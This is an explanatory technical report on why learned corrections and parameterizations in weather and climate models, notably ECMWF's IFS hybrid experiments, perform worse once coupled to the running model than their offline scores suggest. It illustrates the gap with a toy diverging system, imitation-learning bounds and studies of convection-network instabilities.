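# Why learned components that score well offline can perform poorly in a live system

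## Learned corrections, and what offline and online mean

Weather services, climate researchers and engineers who study turbulence use numerical models, which are programs that start from the state of the air or water at one moment, compute its state a short time later, and repeat. These programs make systematic errors, and researchers increasingly place neural networks inside them to reduce those errors. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Researchers usually train the network on an archive, score it on a part left out of training, and install it in the running model if the score is good.

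Zanna, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models*, describe it as common for a network with high skill on stored validation data to perform poorly once it runs inside a climate model. The combined system may gain little accuracy, drift slowly away from reality, or crash. The network's offline score is its accuracy on stored, held-out data. Online performance is the accuracy and stability of the combined system while it runs. Turbulence researchers use the terms *a priori* and *a posteriori* for the same distinction.

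### Stepping a state forward

The description that a model works on is its state, x, a long list of numbers such as the temperature, humidity and wind at every point of a grid. In the simplified climate model that Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) used for their study *Navigating the Noise*, the grid has 64 points from pole to pole, 128 around the globe and 30 vertical levels, nearly 250,000 cells in all. One step covers 30 minutes, so a simulated year takes 17,520 steps. With k for the step number and M for the computation, the model is

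x(k+1) = M(x(k))

and a forecast is M applied again and again, each time to its own last result. M is the host model, the existing system into which someone wants to place a learned component.

The host never gets a step exactly right. Some physical processes are missing from it or poorly represented, some of its settings are badly calibrated, and solving the equations on a grid adds numerical error. Suppose that the air at one grid point should cool from 15.00 °C to 14.98 °C during a step, and the host computes 15.01 °C. Its per-step error at that point is +0.03 °C. A learned correction is a network F, with parameters p, whose output offsets this error at every step:

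x(k+1) = M(x(k)) + F(p, x(k))

In the example, a perfect F would return −0.03 °C. The host and the correction together form the hybrid model. *Batched NN 4D-Var* (Farchi, Chrust and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for the forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with a network of 1,214,876 parameters. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (González-Zamora, Tandeo and colleagues, 2026) has the same idea in continuous time, where the state's rate of change (its tendency) is the sum of a physics term and a learned term. In both versions, the output of F goes into the next state, which is F's next input. The correction therefore affects its own later inputs, which never happens when it is scored on an archive.

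A parameterization is a different kind of component from a correction, although both may use the same kind of network. Clouds, small eddies and other processes smaller than a grid cell still affect the cell's average temperature or wind, so the host needs a formula for their effect, called a parameterization (or a "closure" in turbulence research). A learned parameterization replaces that formula. The networks of Lin and colleagues, for instance, replace small cloud simulations embedded in every grid column and output heating and moistening rates at each level. Switching off a correction restores the original host, but switching off a learned parameterization removes part of the physics, so the old formula has to be put back before the model is usable.

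Parameterizations and corrections usually differ in their training data too. Developers mostly train parameterizations on simulations fine enough to contain the process in question, averaged onto the coarse grid. They train corrections on the host's mismatch with observations, whatever its cause. Zanna and colleagues do both. They trained components for ocean mixing on finer or more detailed simulations, and a separate network of about 100,000 weights to predict the host's error in sea ice concentration, which slowed the model by only 0.3 per cent. Some components resemble both kinds. Their network for ocean eddies adds a term to the model's equations, as a correction would, but it represents one named process.

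### Why training usually happens on stored data

Offline training is ordinary regression. The developer collects input-target pairs and adjusts p until F maps inputs to targets as closely as possible, without running the host. In online training, the developer runs the hybrid model for a number of steps, compares the resulting trajectory with a reference, works out how each parameter contributed to the mismatch, and adjusts the parameters. Two properties of host models make this hard.

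Physics-based weather models are slow. ECMWF reports that its purely data-driven ensemble produces forecasts more than ten times faster than its physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Training multiplies the computation because it passes over the data many times. In *Online model error correction with neural networks* (2024), Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues allowed their offline training up to 2,048 passes over 1,370 days of data. Repeating all of those passes with the weather model in the loop would mean simulating about 7,700 years of weather, although online training would probably need fewer passes. A bigger computer cannot simply split a run into periods and compute them in parallel, because each step needs the result of the one before. *NORi* (2025), a study of a learned ocean parameterization, also notes this limitation.

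Host models are also rarely differentiable. Adjusting p efficiently requires the gradient, a list of how much the final mismatch would change with a small change in each parameter. A parameter affects the mismatch through every later step of the host, so by the chain rule, the gradient depends on the derivatives of M at each of those steps. Machine-learning frameworks compute such derivatives automatically for code written in them, but most hosts are written in Fortran. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine, 2026) reports that the popular Earth system models have 500,000 to 1.3 million lines of code and that none is fully differentiable. Specialists can write the derivative code, known as an adjoint, by hand, but Farchi and colleagues call adjoints rare among modern global weather models and costly to maintain. ECMWF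 has one for a simplified and coarser version of its model, which made a variational method of online training possible. Even when derivatives are available, the standard algorithm keeps every intermediate state in memory for the backward calculation, as González-Zamora and colleagues explain, so memory use grows with the length of the run.

The second obstacle is shrinking. Lahlou and colleagues had language-model agents translate a 19,000-line land surface model into differentiable code, and estimate that getting the gradients right took 10 to 15 hours of human oversight. That model is 1.5 to 4 per cent the size of a full Earth system model, and testing the translation gets harder where components interact. Offline training is still the default.

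### One 12-hour window of data assimilation

Corrections need examples of the host model's errors, but nobody has a complete record of the true atmosphere to compare it with. The nearest substitute comes from data assimilation, which weather centres use to estimate the current state by combining a short forecast with new observations. Observations contain errors and cover the globe unevenly, as ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation explains, while the forecast covers every grid point but inherits the model's faults. ECMWF receives about 800 million observations each day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and become available for use (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, *From space to forecast*).

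ECMWF works in windows of 12 hours, one from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC and one from 21:00 to 09:00. Take an invented case at a single grid point. At 09:00 the short forecast, which started from the previous window's estimate, gives 15.0 °C. A thermometer there reads 13.0 °C. The two disagree by 2.0 °C, and the assimilation has to decide how far to move. It does so by weighing their typical errors. If the forecast is usually off by 1.0 °C and the thermometer by 0.5 °C, the weight on the disagreement is

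K = 1.0² / (1.0² + 0.5²) = 0.8

and the new estimate is

15.0 + 0.8 × (13.0 − 15.0) = 13.4 °C

This estimate, 13.4 °C, is the analysis, and the analysis minus the forecast, −1.6 °C, is the analysis increment. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (Bach, 2026) uses the general formula for whole states, which has the same form, except that K is a matrix that also adjusts unmeasured variables.

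According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the operational procedure sorts the observations from a 12-hour window into 48 slots of 15 minutes each. It then looks for the change to the state at the start of the window that brings the whole trajectory closest to the observations without straying too far from the forecast. The next short forecast starts from the analysis, and the cycle repeats.

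A single increment of −1.6 °C is weak evidence of model error, since a passing front in the wrong place could produce it. If the increment at that point is negative window after window, the host probably runs too warm there. Researchers therefore use increments as a stand-in for model error and train networks to predict them from the state. Bach attributes the method's popularity to convenience, since weather centres already archive the increments and nobody has to modify or rerun the assimilation system to use them. The stand-in is imperfect even in the toy case. If the true temperature was 13.0 °C, the increment captured only four-fifths of the error. A thermometer that always read too low would also produce negative increments, even if the model were perfect.

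### The scores

Three measures recur in offline evaluation. Suppose the actual increments in three cases were −1.6, +0.8 and −0.4 °C, and the network predicted −1.0, +0.4 and 0.0 °C. Its absolute errors are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 °C.

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, here 0.48 °C. It has the same units as the predicted quantity, and squaring gives large errors more weight. The RMSE alone is not enough to judge whether 0.48 °C is good.

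Relative squared error divides the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared targets, which is the total squared error with no correction. Here it is 0.68 / 3.36, or 0.20. A value of 0 means perfect prediction, 1 means the network does no better than no correction, and anything above 1 means it does worse.

R² is the share of the targets' variance that the predictions explain. A perfect score is 1, whereas a perfect relative squared error is 0, and R² compares the predictions with always predicting the average target instead of zero. In the example, R² is 0.76, while 1 minus the relative squared error is 0.80. They differ because the three increments average −0.4 °C. When the average is near zero, as Farchi and colleagues found in 2024 was approximately true of ECMWF's increments, R² is about 1 minus the relative squared error, so a relative squared error of 0.75 means the predictions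 explain about a quarter of the variance.

RMSE is used both offline and online, but for different quantities. Offline, Lin and colleagues compute it for rates of heating and moistening, one step at a time. Online, they compute it for the temperature and humidity of a simulated climate after the network has acted thousands of times. Weather researchers usually quote online RMSE as a percentage change against the host alone, so −3 per cent means the hybrid's forecast error is 3 per cent smaller. The inputs also differ between offline and online tests. In the turbulence study *Approaching the optimal closure* (2026), the *a priori* test gives each closure the exact velocity field from a fully resolved simulation, smoothed to the coarse grid. The *a posteriori* test starts a coarse simulation from such a field, and the closure then receives whatever velocities that simulation generates.

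The simplest online measure is stability, meaning whether a run finishes without its values growing until it crashes. The result depends on the length of the run. Lin and colleagues count a hybrid model as stable if it gets through one simulated year, and report the share of runs that do. They compute online error only for those runs, so a low error for a design that often crashes describes only the runs that finished. Comparing designs therefore requires both the error and the share of stable runs.

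Drift is a slow, systematic departure from the reference without a crash. If nothing in the host opposes it, a remaining error of 0.01 °C per half-hour step adds up to almost 5 °C in ten days. An error of 0.01 °C would barely affect an offline score, and the run would still count as stable. *Sounding the Black Box* (2026), a study of training inside physical simulators, notes that components trained on single-step errors often drift once the solver's feedback acts on them. It also lists cases in which offline training gave stable climate or ocean runs, helped by physical constraints or added randomness.

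### Two meanings of "online training"

The literature uses "online training" in two senses, both described by Farchi and colleagues in their 2026 paper. In data assimilation, training is offline when the complete dataset exists before training begins, and online when the parameters change as new observations arrive, window after window. In machine learning, training is online if the host model runs inside the training procedure and offline if it does not.

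For years the difference hardly mattered, because the existing methods were offline in both senses or online in both. The 2026 method draws archived windows in random order, which makes it offline to an assimilation specialist, but it runs the hybrid model through each window to update the network, which makes it online in the machine-learning sense. Its developers use the machine-learning sense. That sense also suits this report better, because what a network can learn about its effect on the host model depends on whether the host runs during training, not on the date of the data. Online training here means training with the host model in the loop, in whatever order the data come.

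Online training is different from online performance. A developer can measure the online performance of a network trained entirely offline by running it inside the host, and can also compute an offline score for a network trained online.

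## The gap as measured in ECMWF's weather model

Farchi and colleagues built a neural network to correct ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model behind the centre's forecasts. It is the best-documented example of a learned component that scored well offline but less well in service. They circulated the study in March 2024, and a journal published it in 2025. They tested the same network offline and online, found that it worked best in different parts of the atmosphere in the two tests, and suggested why.

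### One network, two tests

The network treats each vertical column of air separately. Its inputs are the temperature, the vorticity (how fast the air spins about a vertical axis) and the divergence (how fast it spreads out horizontally) at 137 levels, plus the logarithm of the surface pressure, which makes 3 × 137 + 1 = 412 numbers. Eight more inputs encode latitude, longitude, time of day and day of the year. Four hidden layers of 512 units turn these into 412 corrections, one for each weather input. The network has about 1.2 million parameters. The column design suited ECMWF's computers, which may hold neighbouring columns on different processors, but it gives the network no direct information about the air on either side.

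The training examples came from ECMWF's archive for 2017 to 2021. Each one pairs the analysis at the start of a 12-hour window with the increment at the start of the next, so the network has to predict the host's error 12 hours ahead from the current state. The developers kept only patterns with wavelengths of about 2,700 km or more, partly for practical reasons and partly because they expected the host's errors to be most prominent at large scales. They trained on 2,740 snapshots and held back others, mostly from 2021, for the offline test.

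The online test ran the network in cycle 48r1 of the IFS through June, July and August 2022, with a new analysis every 12 hours and forecasts out to ten days. The hybrid model divided the network's 12-hour output evenly among the time steps and added one share at each step.

The offline and online tests used different benchmarks. The offline test measured the network against the uncorrected host model. The online test measured it against ECMWF's standard research configuration, which already estimates part of the host's error during assimilation, between the 100 and 10 hPa pressure levels, and offsets it. (Air pressure is about 1,000 hPa at sea level and falls with height, reaching 100 hPa at roughly 16 km.) A small online gain is therefore an improvement on a system that was already partly corrected.

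### What the offline score contained

On the stored test data, the relative squared error was 0.754 for temperature, 0.759 for surface pressure and 0.919 for divergence. The network thus predicted about a quarter of the increments' squared size for the first two variables and 8 per cent for divergence. An error of 0 is unattainable because increments also contain observation errors and misplaced weather. On this offline test, the network was a large advance over a smaller one that Bonavita and Laloyaux built at ECMWF in 2020, which was trained on 243 snapshots and scored 0.982 for temperature and 0.880 for surface pressure.

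Much of that score may reflect recurring patterns and not the weather of the day. *Hybrid models at ECMWF* (Farchi, Chrust and colleagues, 2026) compares a later version of the network with the climatological increment, an average that ignores the current state of the atmosphere. For surface pressure, the average scored 0.769 and the network 0.768. For temperature, the average scored 0.779 and the network 0.726, so the network did add something there. Removing a recurring error can still improve forecasts. But a score that comes mostly from correcting recurring errors is weak evidence that the network responds correctly to changes in the state, which happen constantly in a running model.

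The 2024 study also found that the network's predictions were too smooth, underestimating the spatial variance of the increments by a factor of 1.5 to 10, depending on the variable. Squared-error training encourages this because it penalizes a sharp pattern in slightly the wrong place twice, once where the network put it and once where it should have been. The network's temperature predictions were clearly better in summer than in winter. The developers suspect that winter errors come more from misplaced fronts, which are hard to predict, and summer errors more from persistent faults in the host model, such as in the depth of the cold layer near the ground at night. The online test ran only in the northern summer, which may have favoured the network.

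### Where the tests disagreed

Forecasts of large-scale weather are usually judged by the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up. In the online test, the network reduced the RMSE of this height by 1 to 2 per cent in both hemispheres. Temperature forecasts improved most above the 100 hPa level. Below that level, they improved outside the tropics but got somewhat worse within them at long lead times. A twin network with nearly the same offline scores, trained to correct the short forecast after it had run, made the 500 hPa height forecasts worse.

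Offline, the network was most accurate near the ground, and its temperature predictions between 100 and 10 hPa were worse than no correction. Online, the errors were lowest in the upper levels. Offline scores alone would have led developers to keep the correction near the ground and remove it from the layer where it helped most.

The developers gave two main causes for the gap. The IFS version in the online test differed from the versions that produced the training data, and offline training neglected the interaction between the host model and the correction. They considered the second cause more important, which they said was a judgement from experience. They did not run an ablation, an experiment that removes one suspected cause at a time and measures what changes.

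The developers' diagnostics suggest a simpler explanation for part of the reversal. In June 2020, ECMWF's operational system began to put part of the host's stratospheric error into a separate term, so the increments no longer contained all of it. Most of the training data came from before the change and all of the test data from after it. The network may therefore have predicted that error reasonably well and still scored badly, because the test targets contained only part of it. The developers give this as the probable reason for the poor offline score at those heights. They don't list it as a separate cause, although it could count as part of the version difference. If it accounts for much of the reversal, the offline test was misleading about the upper levels for a reason unrelated to feedback.

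### The 2026 repeat

In October 2026, Farchi and colleagues repeated the offline training without the version difference. They first produced a small reanalysis (a re-run of data assimilation over past years with one fixed model version) using cycle 49r1 at the same resolution as the later online runs. This also kept all of the host's error in the increments. The network design was the same, and the offline scores were almost the same.

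They then ran 183 ten-day forecasts, one every 48 hours throughout 2025, with and without the correction. Both sets started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and this time the online benchmark was the uncorrected host model. The hybrid model recomputed the correction every three hours instead of every twelve. They switched the correction off between 30°S and 30°N, where it had made forecasts worse.

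The correction reduced RMSE by at most about 4 per cent for both the 500 hPa height and the temperature at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up. The gain peaked after one to two days and then faded. The network never corrects the 500 hPa height directly, so that gain must have come through the weather model's equations, as better temperatures, pressures and winds led to better heights. The interaction between the network and the model, which offline training ignores, can evidently improve forecasts as well as degrade them.

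If the version difference had been the main cause of the 2024 gap, removing it should have brought the forecast gain much closer to the offline score. The gain stayed modest, which supports the developers' earlier ranking, but only moderately, because the new experiment also changed the benchmark, the update interval, the region and the season. It also started every forecast from the operational analysis instead of the hybrid's own assimilation.

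Farchi and colleagues now describe converting a 12-hour increment into a per-step correction as the main limitation of offline training. Dividing the increment evenly across time steps assumes that error grows at a steady rate, which it does not. In the April 2026 slides *Building a performant hybrid model framework for the IFS*, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues likewise warn that increments can differ significantly from the host model's instantaneous errors.

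### How much of the gap is a change of units

The 2026 study calls its 4 per cent gain modest and sets it beside the 25 per cent of the temperature increments' variance that the network explains offline. Those two numbers are in different units. The 25 per cent refers to squared error and the 4 per cent to its square root. Removing a quarter of the squared error leaves

√0.75 = 0.866

of the RMSE, a reduction of 13 per cent. Going the other way, a 4 per cent cut in RMSE is a cut of 1 − 0.96², or about 8 per cent, in squared error. In either unit the offline figure is about three times the online one, whereas the raw numbers suggest a factor of six. For divergence, the offline score of 0.919 is worth only about 4 per cent of RMSE to begin with.

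The offline scores also depend on the scale of the patterns. Those above count only wavelengths of 2,700 km and more, while a forecast has errors at every scale. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model*, a set of undated slides by Farchi, Chrust and colleagues, gives scores for another version of the network on fields with about eight times finer detail. The relative squared error rose from 0.619 to 0.835 for temperature and from 0.764 to 0.969 for surface pressure. A surface-pressure score of 0.969 corresponds to a 1.6 per cent reduction in RMSE, which is no larger than the gains that the 2024 study measured online for the 500 hPa height.

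Forecast error also includes errors in the starting state, which correcting the host model cannot undo. To show their effect, Farchi and colleagues compared two sets of uncorrected forecasts for 2024, one started from the operational analyses and the other from analyses made on a coarser grid. The forecasts from the coarser analyses were systematically worse, particularly for temperature at short lead times.

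A calculation with invented error shares shows how this dilutes the gain. Suppose that the host causes half of the squared error in a forecast, the starting state causes the other half, and the correction removes a quarter of the host's share. The total squared error falls by an eighth and the RMSE by 6.5 per cent. If the host causes only 31 per cent of the squared error, the RMSE falls by 4 per cent, matching the largest gain in the 2025 forecasts. The calculation does not measure the dilution at ECMWF, because the shares are invented and the offline 25 per cent refers to increments, which already mix both kinds of error over 12 hours.

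Units, scale and dilution could together account for much of the gap's size, but they less easily explain why the gain fades. In the simplest picture, every error grows by the same factor each day, whatever its origin. The host model keeps adding new error, so its share of the total rises and then levels off. A correction that kept removing the same fraction of the host's error would therefore show a gain that rises and then holds, until the forecasts are so poor that all versions are about equally wrong. The measured gain instead began to shrink after the second day, which Farchi and colleagues take as a sign that the correction is poorly matched to the states the model reaches later in a forecast. Real errors grow at different rates at different scales, so the fading suggests this mismatch but doesn't prove it.

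### The inference in four premises

Developers rarely write out the reasoning that takes them from a good offline score to a network in service. It needs four premises:

1. The inputs that the network receives in the running system resemble the inputs in the stored test set.
2. The target that the developers fitted is the quantity that the host needs.
3. The host in the running system is the one that produced the data.
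4. The score weighs errors as the running system does.

If all four conditions hold, a network that removes error in the archive should also remove it in the live system. An ordinary offline score doesn't test these conditions, so any of them can fail without changing the score.

At ECMWF, the live inputs are the same kind as the offline ones only at the start of a forecast. Every input in the offline test was an analysis. In the 2025 forecasts, the hybrid model computed the correction about 80 times over ten days of forecast, and only the first input was an analysis. The model produced the rest itself, so they already included the effects of every earlier correction.

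The premise about targets is always somewhat wrong because each increment is split evenly across the window. With half-hour steps, an increment of −1.6 °C becomes 24 equal shares of about −0.07 °C. If most of the host model's error arises in the few hours after sunrise, those shares are too small in the morning and too large for the rest of the window. The offline score doesn't detect this because it measures only the total, which is still correct.

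The 2024 study used data from several IFS versions and then ran the network in a newer one, so the premise about the host was false. The premise very nearly held in the 2026 repeat.

The offline score and the live forecast weight errors differently. The offline score adds up squared errors over the globe, so it counts an error that dies out within hours the same as an equally large one that grows into a misplaced storm. The running model amplifies some errors and damps others. It also accumulates small errors of constant sign, which may be why the network did so well online in the stratosphere. The developers describe the host model's errors there as large in scale, slow to change and predictable, so a modest correction can keep improving the forecast for ten days. Near the ground, the network captured a larger share of the increments, but that did not make it more useful to the forecast.

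In 2024 the developers' preferred explanation was "neglected interaction", which covers several of these premises at once. The correction changes the inputs that the network receives. It also changes the targets, because a partly corrected host makes different errors from the one in the archive. The host's response determines which of the network's mistakes matter, and so how errors should be weighted. If interaction matters more than the version difference, as the developers thought, most of the trouble lies in the inputs, the targets and the weights, but it is unclear which of these matters most. The 2026 emphasis on dividing increments evenly points to the targets. No published ECMWF experiment has yet changed one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

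## How a correction changes the inputs it later receives

The first premise is that the inputs in the running system resemble those in the stored test set. In a hybrid model, this can be false even when the weather and the software have not changed, because the correction helps produce its own later inputs.

Suppose that on a calm night the network cools the lowest air by 0.02 °C too much. In the colder air, the host condenses a little vapour into fog, which changes how much heat the ground loses and, after sunrise, how much sunlight reaches it. The network's next inputs then describe a cold, foggy column where the archive has a clear one. If the training data held few such columns, the network's next output may be worse, and that will affect the host too. In an offline test, the same mistake is a single 0.02 °C error because it doesn't change later inputs.

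The host may amplify the mistake or damp it, depending on how the network and the host respond to each other. The size of the offline error is a poor predictor of which will happen.

### A perfect offline score and a run that diverges

A system with one variable shows how little a perfect offline score can guarantee. The truth, the host and the learned correction are

truth: x(k+1) = 0.9x(k)
host: x(k+1) = x(k)
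correction: F = x(k) − 0.99x(k−1)

The host leaves the value unchanged when it should shrink by a tenth, so it needs a correction of −0.1x(k). The network takes the current and previous values as inputs. On true data the previous value is always x(k)/0.9, so 0.99x(k−1) equals 1.1x(k) and F is exactly −0.1x(k). The network's error is therefore zero on every stored example, including the held-out ones.

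Inside the host, the recursion becomes

x(k+1) = 2x(k) − 0.99x(k−1)

Solutions of the form rᵏ must satisfy r² − 2r + 0.99 = 0, which has the roots 0.9 and 1.1. Every run is therefore the sum of a part that shrinks by a tenth per step, as the true values do, and a part that grows by a tenth per step. The stored data contain only the shrinking part. Suppose a run starts with the correct previous value, 1.111, but a current value of 1.001 instead of 1.

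| Step | True value | Error of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.036 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.646 |

After 50 steps the hybrid is at about 0.65, while the true value is 0.005. Starting from the exact value would only delay this error, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers at about one part in 10¹⁶, and an error of that size would grow to 1 after roughly 370 steps.

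The training data could not rule this formula out, because any F = ax(k) + bx(k−1) with a + b/0.9 = −0.1 fits them perfectly. The resulting hybrid always has one root at 0.9 and the other at −b/0.9, so the run diverges if b is below −0.9 or above 0.9. The correct formula, with a = −0.1 and b = 0, has the same offline score as the formulas that diverge.

Noise in the training data would help a regression choose between formulas that otherwise fit equally well. If the real system received a small random kick at every step, x(k) would no longer be a fixed multiple of x(k−1), and with enough data a regression would recover a = −0.1 and b = 0. Measurement noise in the inputs also helps, but doesn't lead the regression to these exact values. The formula with coefficients 1 and −0.99 passes on about 200 times as much noise variance as −0.1x(k), so a regression on noisy inputs and clean targets avoids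 that formula. With weak noise, the regression gives coefficients near a = −0.045 and b = −0.050, for which the second root is 0.055 and harmless. Strong noise shrinks both coefficients further and makes the correction too weak.

Noise in the test data would have a much smaller effect. Input noise of 0.001 would give the divergent formula an error of about 0.0014 on a correction of about 0.1, so its score would still look excellent.

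### What an offline error rate guarantees

Imitation learning has a theory of this loop. An expert performs a task, a program learns to copy the expert's action in each situation, and the program then acts alone, so that each action affects the situation it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. The statement in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

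J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps in a run, and J is the run's expected total cost, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is an offline score. It is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits.

Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert, so ε applies, and the chance of a first mistake during the run is at most Tε. After that mistake, the learner may be in a state the expert never visited, where ε no longer applies. In the worst case, every remaining step has a cost of 1, which adds up to at most T. Multiplying this by the chance of a mistake gives the bound T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can reach 10. If each mistake affected only one step, the total would be 0.1.

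Ross and colleagues quote an example by Kääriäinen in which the worst case occurs. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it, and at test time it receives its own last prediction as input. The expected number of mistakes is the same as if each slip switched the program between right and wrong answers until the next slip. For a sequence of 100 items and an error rate of 0.001, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

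Gathering data under the learner's own behaviour improves the bound. Suppose ε is now the error rate at the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 3, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.3. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, u is about as large as T and the improvement disappears.

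They collect such data with DAgger (dataset aggregation), which first fits a learner to the expert's runs. Then, in each of many rounds, it runs the learner, records the states the learner reaches, gets the right action for each one from the expert, adds these pairs to the data and fits the learner again.

In the one-variable system, one such example is enough. At the off-track state with previous value 1.111 and current value 1.001, the right correction is −0.1001, but the learned formula returns −0.0990. Among formulas linear in the two values, only a = −0.1 and b = 0 fit both this example and the archive. The procedure requires knowing the right correction at a state the true system never reached. For a weather model, the nearest equivalent is to run data assimilation on the hybrid itself, a remedy that Zanna and colleagues outline.

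*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic cost partly depends on how the learner is fitted. This result requires a deterministic expert whose behaviour the learner can represent exactly, one rule shared by all time steps, and a logarithmic loss, which penalizes the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. For a given number of demonstrations, the upper bound on the cost then grows only in proportion to T, even without data from the learner's own runs. A learned correction is unlikely to meet these conditions, because the host's true error depends on details that the network never receives.

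The problem is worse when outputs are continuous. A predicted heating rate is never exactly right, so an error rate that counts every deviation would be 1 and the bound would be trivial. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which the dynamics and the expert are both smooth and stable, yet the ratio of the error in execution to the error on the expert's data grows exponentially with the length of the run. This holds for every learning method that returns a simple, smooth policy. These are worst cases, but they describe the one-variable system better than T²ε does, because that system's error also grows by a constant factor per step.

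*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points to the same weakness in the data. Training a policy on an expert's runs can guarantee a match with the expert only near those runs. Adding exploratory data widens the region where they match.

### Waves that grow on the network's own heating

Climate researchers have found errors that grow through this feedback in learned components. In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) studied networks that replaced a climate model's formula for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces thunderstorms. One network, trained on 80 days of a simulation with a 4 km grid, averaged to 160 km, crashed its host model after six days. Another, trained on a climate model with small cloud simulations embedded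 in each grid column, crashed every run within about two weeks. Earlier networks of this kind had simulated a single column of air accurately but became unstable once the host model's winds connected the columns.

The authors suspected gravity waves, the fast ripples that form when buoyancy pulls displaced air back towards its level. A network can feed such a wave. It heats a moist column, the heated air rises, the motion brings up more moisture from below, and the network responds with more heating. To test a network for this, they took four steps:

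1. They computed how its heating and moistening at every level respond to a small change in temperature or humidity at every other level. The result is a matrix that stands in for the network near one typical state.
2. They joined this matrix to simplified equations in which vertical motion changes temperature and humidity, and buoyancy changes vertical motion. The equations have one horizontal dimension, no rotation and no background wind.
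3. For each wavelength they computed the eigenvalues of the combined system. These play the part of the roots 0.9 and 1.1, and give each wave pattern's growth rate and speed.
4. They compared the growing patterns with what happened when the network ran in the full model.

Crashes were associated with growing waves that travelled faster than about 5 m/s, but not with growing patterns that stood still. In the network that crashed after six days, one wave about 6,300 km long moved at 44 m/s and grew at a rate of 1.29 per day, fast enough to increase tenfold in under two days.

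The cause appears to be a redundancy like the one between x(k) and x(k−1). Deep convection carries moisture to the upper air, so upper-air humidity strongly predicts rainfall in the training data, and a network can treat it as a cause of rain. This makes no difference offline, but in a running model any stray moisture there then triggers heating. In the analysis, removing only the upper-air humidity inputs or only the upper-air temperature inputs left fast-moving, growing waves. Removing both reduced the top speed of the growing waves to about 1 m/s, and a network trained without either had already run stably.

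The same cut did not help the network trained on embedded cloud simulations, which still crashed after about three days. The authors instead fed this network 128 randomly perturbed copies of each input and used the average output. Their linear analysis indicated that the fast waves would die out at a perturbation of about 16 per cent. In the full climate model, no run with 15 per cent or less lasted beyond 21 days, and longer runs became possible at 20 per cent. The prediction was fairly close even though the analysis left out rotation, which matters outside the tropics, where the crashes began. But the evidence comes from a handful of networks, and the authors advised against the averaging as a general cure because large perturbations push the inputs outside the training data.

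Brenowitz and colleagues speculated that the crashes happen in two stages. Growing waves first carry the model to the edge of its training data. The network then has to extrapolate, and since nothing limits its output, the run quickly blows up.

Lin and colleagues leave humidity above about 55 hPa out of all their networks, partly because of the 2020 results. But they find out which designs crash by running large numbers of hybrids rather than relying on a linear analysis.

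### How unfamiliar the inputs become

Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), including Brenowitz and Bretherton from the 2020 team, measured the second stage in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*. They used a coarse climate model with a learned correction, trained to predict the nudges that kept a coarse run close to a fine-grid simulation. One version corrected temperature and humidity at 79 levels. Another also corrected the winds, and it crashed after 38 days.

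The authors then fitted a detector to the training columns and set its threshold so that it flagged none of them. During a run, the detector checked every column of air at every 15-minute step and switched the correction off wherever it flagged the column as unfamiliar. In the runs with wind corrections, the flagged share of the globe soon jumped to between 40 and 70 per cent, then stayed fairly steady. These runs completed the year.

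The uncorrected host also drifts away from a nudged run, so some columns would look unfamiliar even without a network. A comparison of two runs suggests that this drift explains the smaller part of the unfamiliar columns. Over the year, a detector that used only temperature flagged 2.5 per cent of columns in the run that corrected temperature and humidity, and 40 per cent in the run that also corrected winds. Both runs used the same host and detector, so the wind corrections must have produced most of the unfamiliar states in the second run.

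Switching off the correction in those columns improved the simulated climate. The best run, whose detector also used humidity, reduced the RMSE of the time-averaged temperature at 850 hPa from 2.09 °C for the uncorrected host to 1.53 °C, and that of rainfall from 1.78 to 1.24 mm per day. This run used the network in only about half of the columns. The network's outputs were evidently useful in familiar columns and harmful elsewhere, a difference that a single offline score cannot show.

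A cruder detector flagged a column only if some value lay outside its range in the training data. It prevented the crash, but the temperature error rose to 5.15 °C. Because this detector checks each variable separately, it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. In the one-variable system, a previous value of 1.111 and a current value of 1.001 would both pass such a check, but together they start the divergence.

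### Faults that cancel

An accurate correction can also lead the host model into new states. Developers tune climate models by adjusting uncertain settings until the results match observations, and the match may depend on errors that offset one another. Suppose a model's clouds are too thin and let 6 watts too much sunlight reach each square metre of sea, while its ocean mixing is too strong and carries 6 watts too much heat downwards, so the surface temperature is correct. If a learned component corrects the clouds perfectly, the surface receives 6 watts less per square metre but still loses too much heat to the ocean below, so it cools. The forecast gets worse, and the cloud component soon receives colder inputs than its training data contained.

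A learned parameterization can upset errors that cancel each other, because it replaces one process and leaves the others unchanged. A correction trained on analysis increments is fitted to the net error, so it need not disturb errors that cancel within the variables it corrects. It can still disturb the balance between those variables and the ones it doesn't correct.

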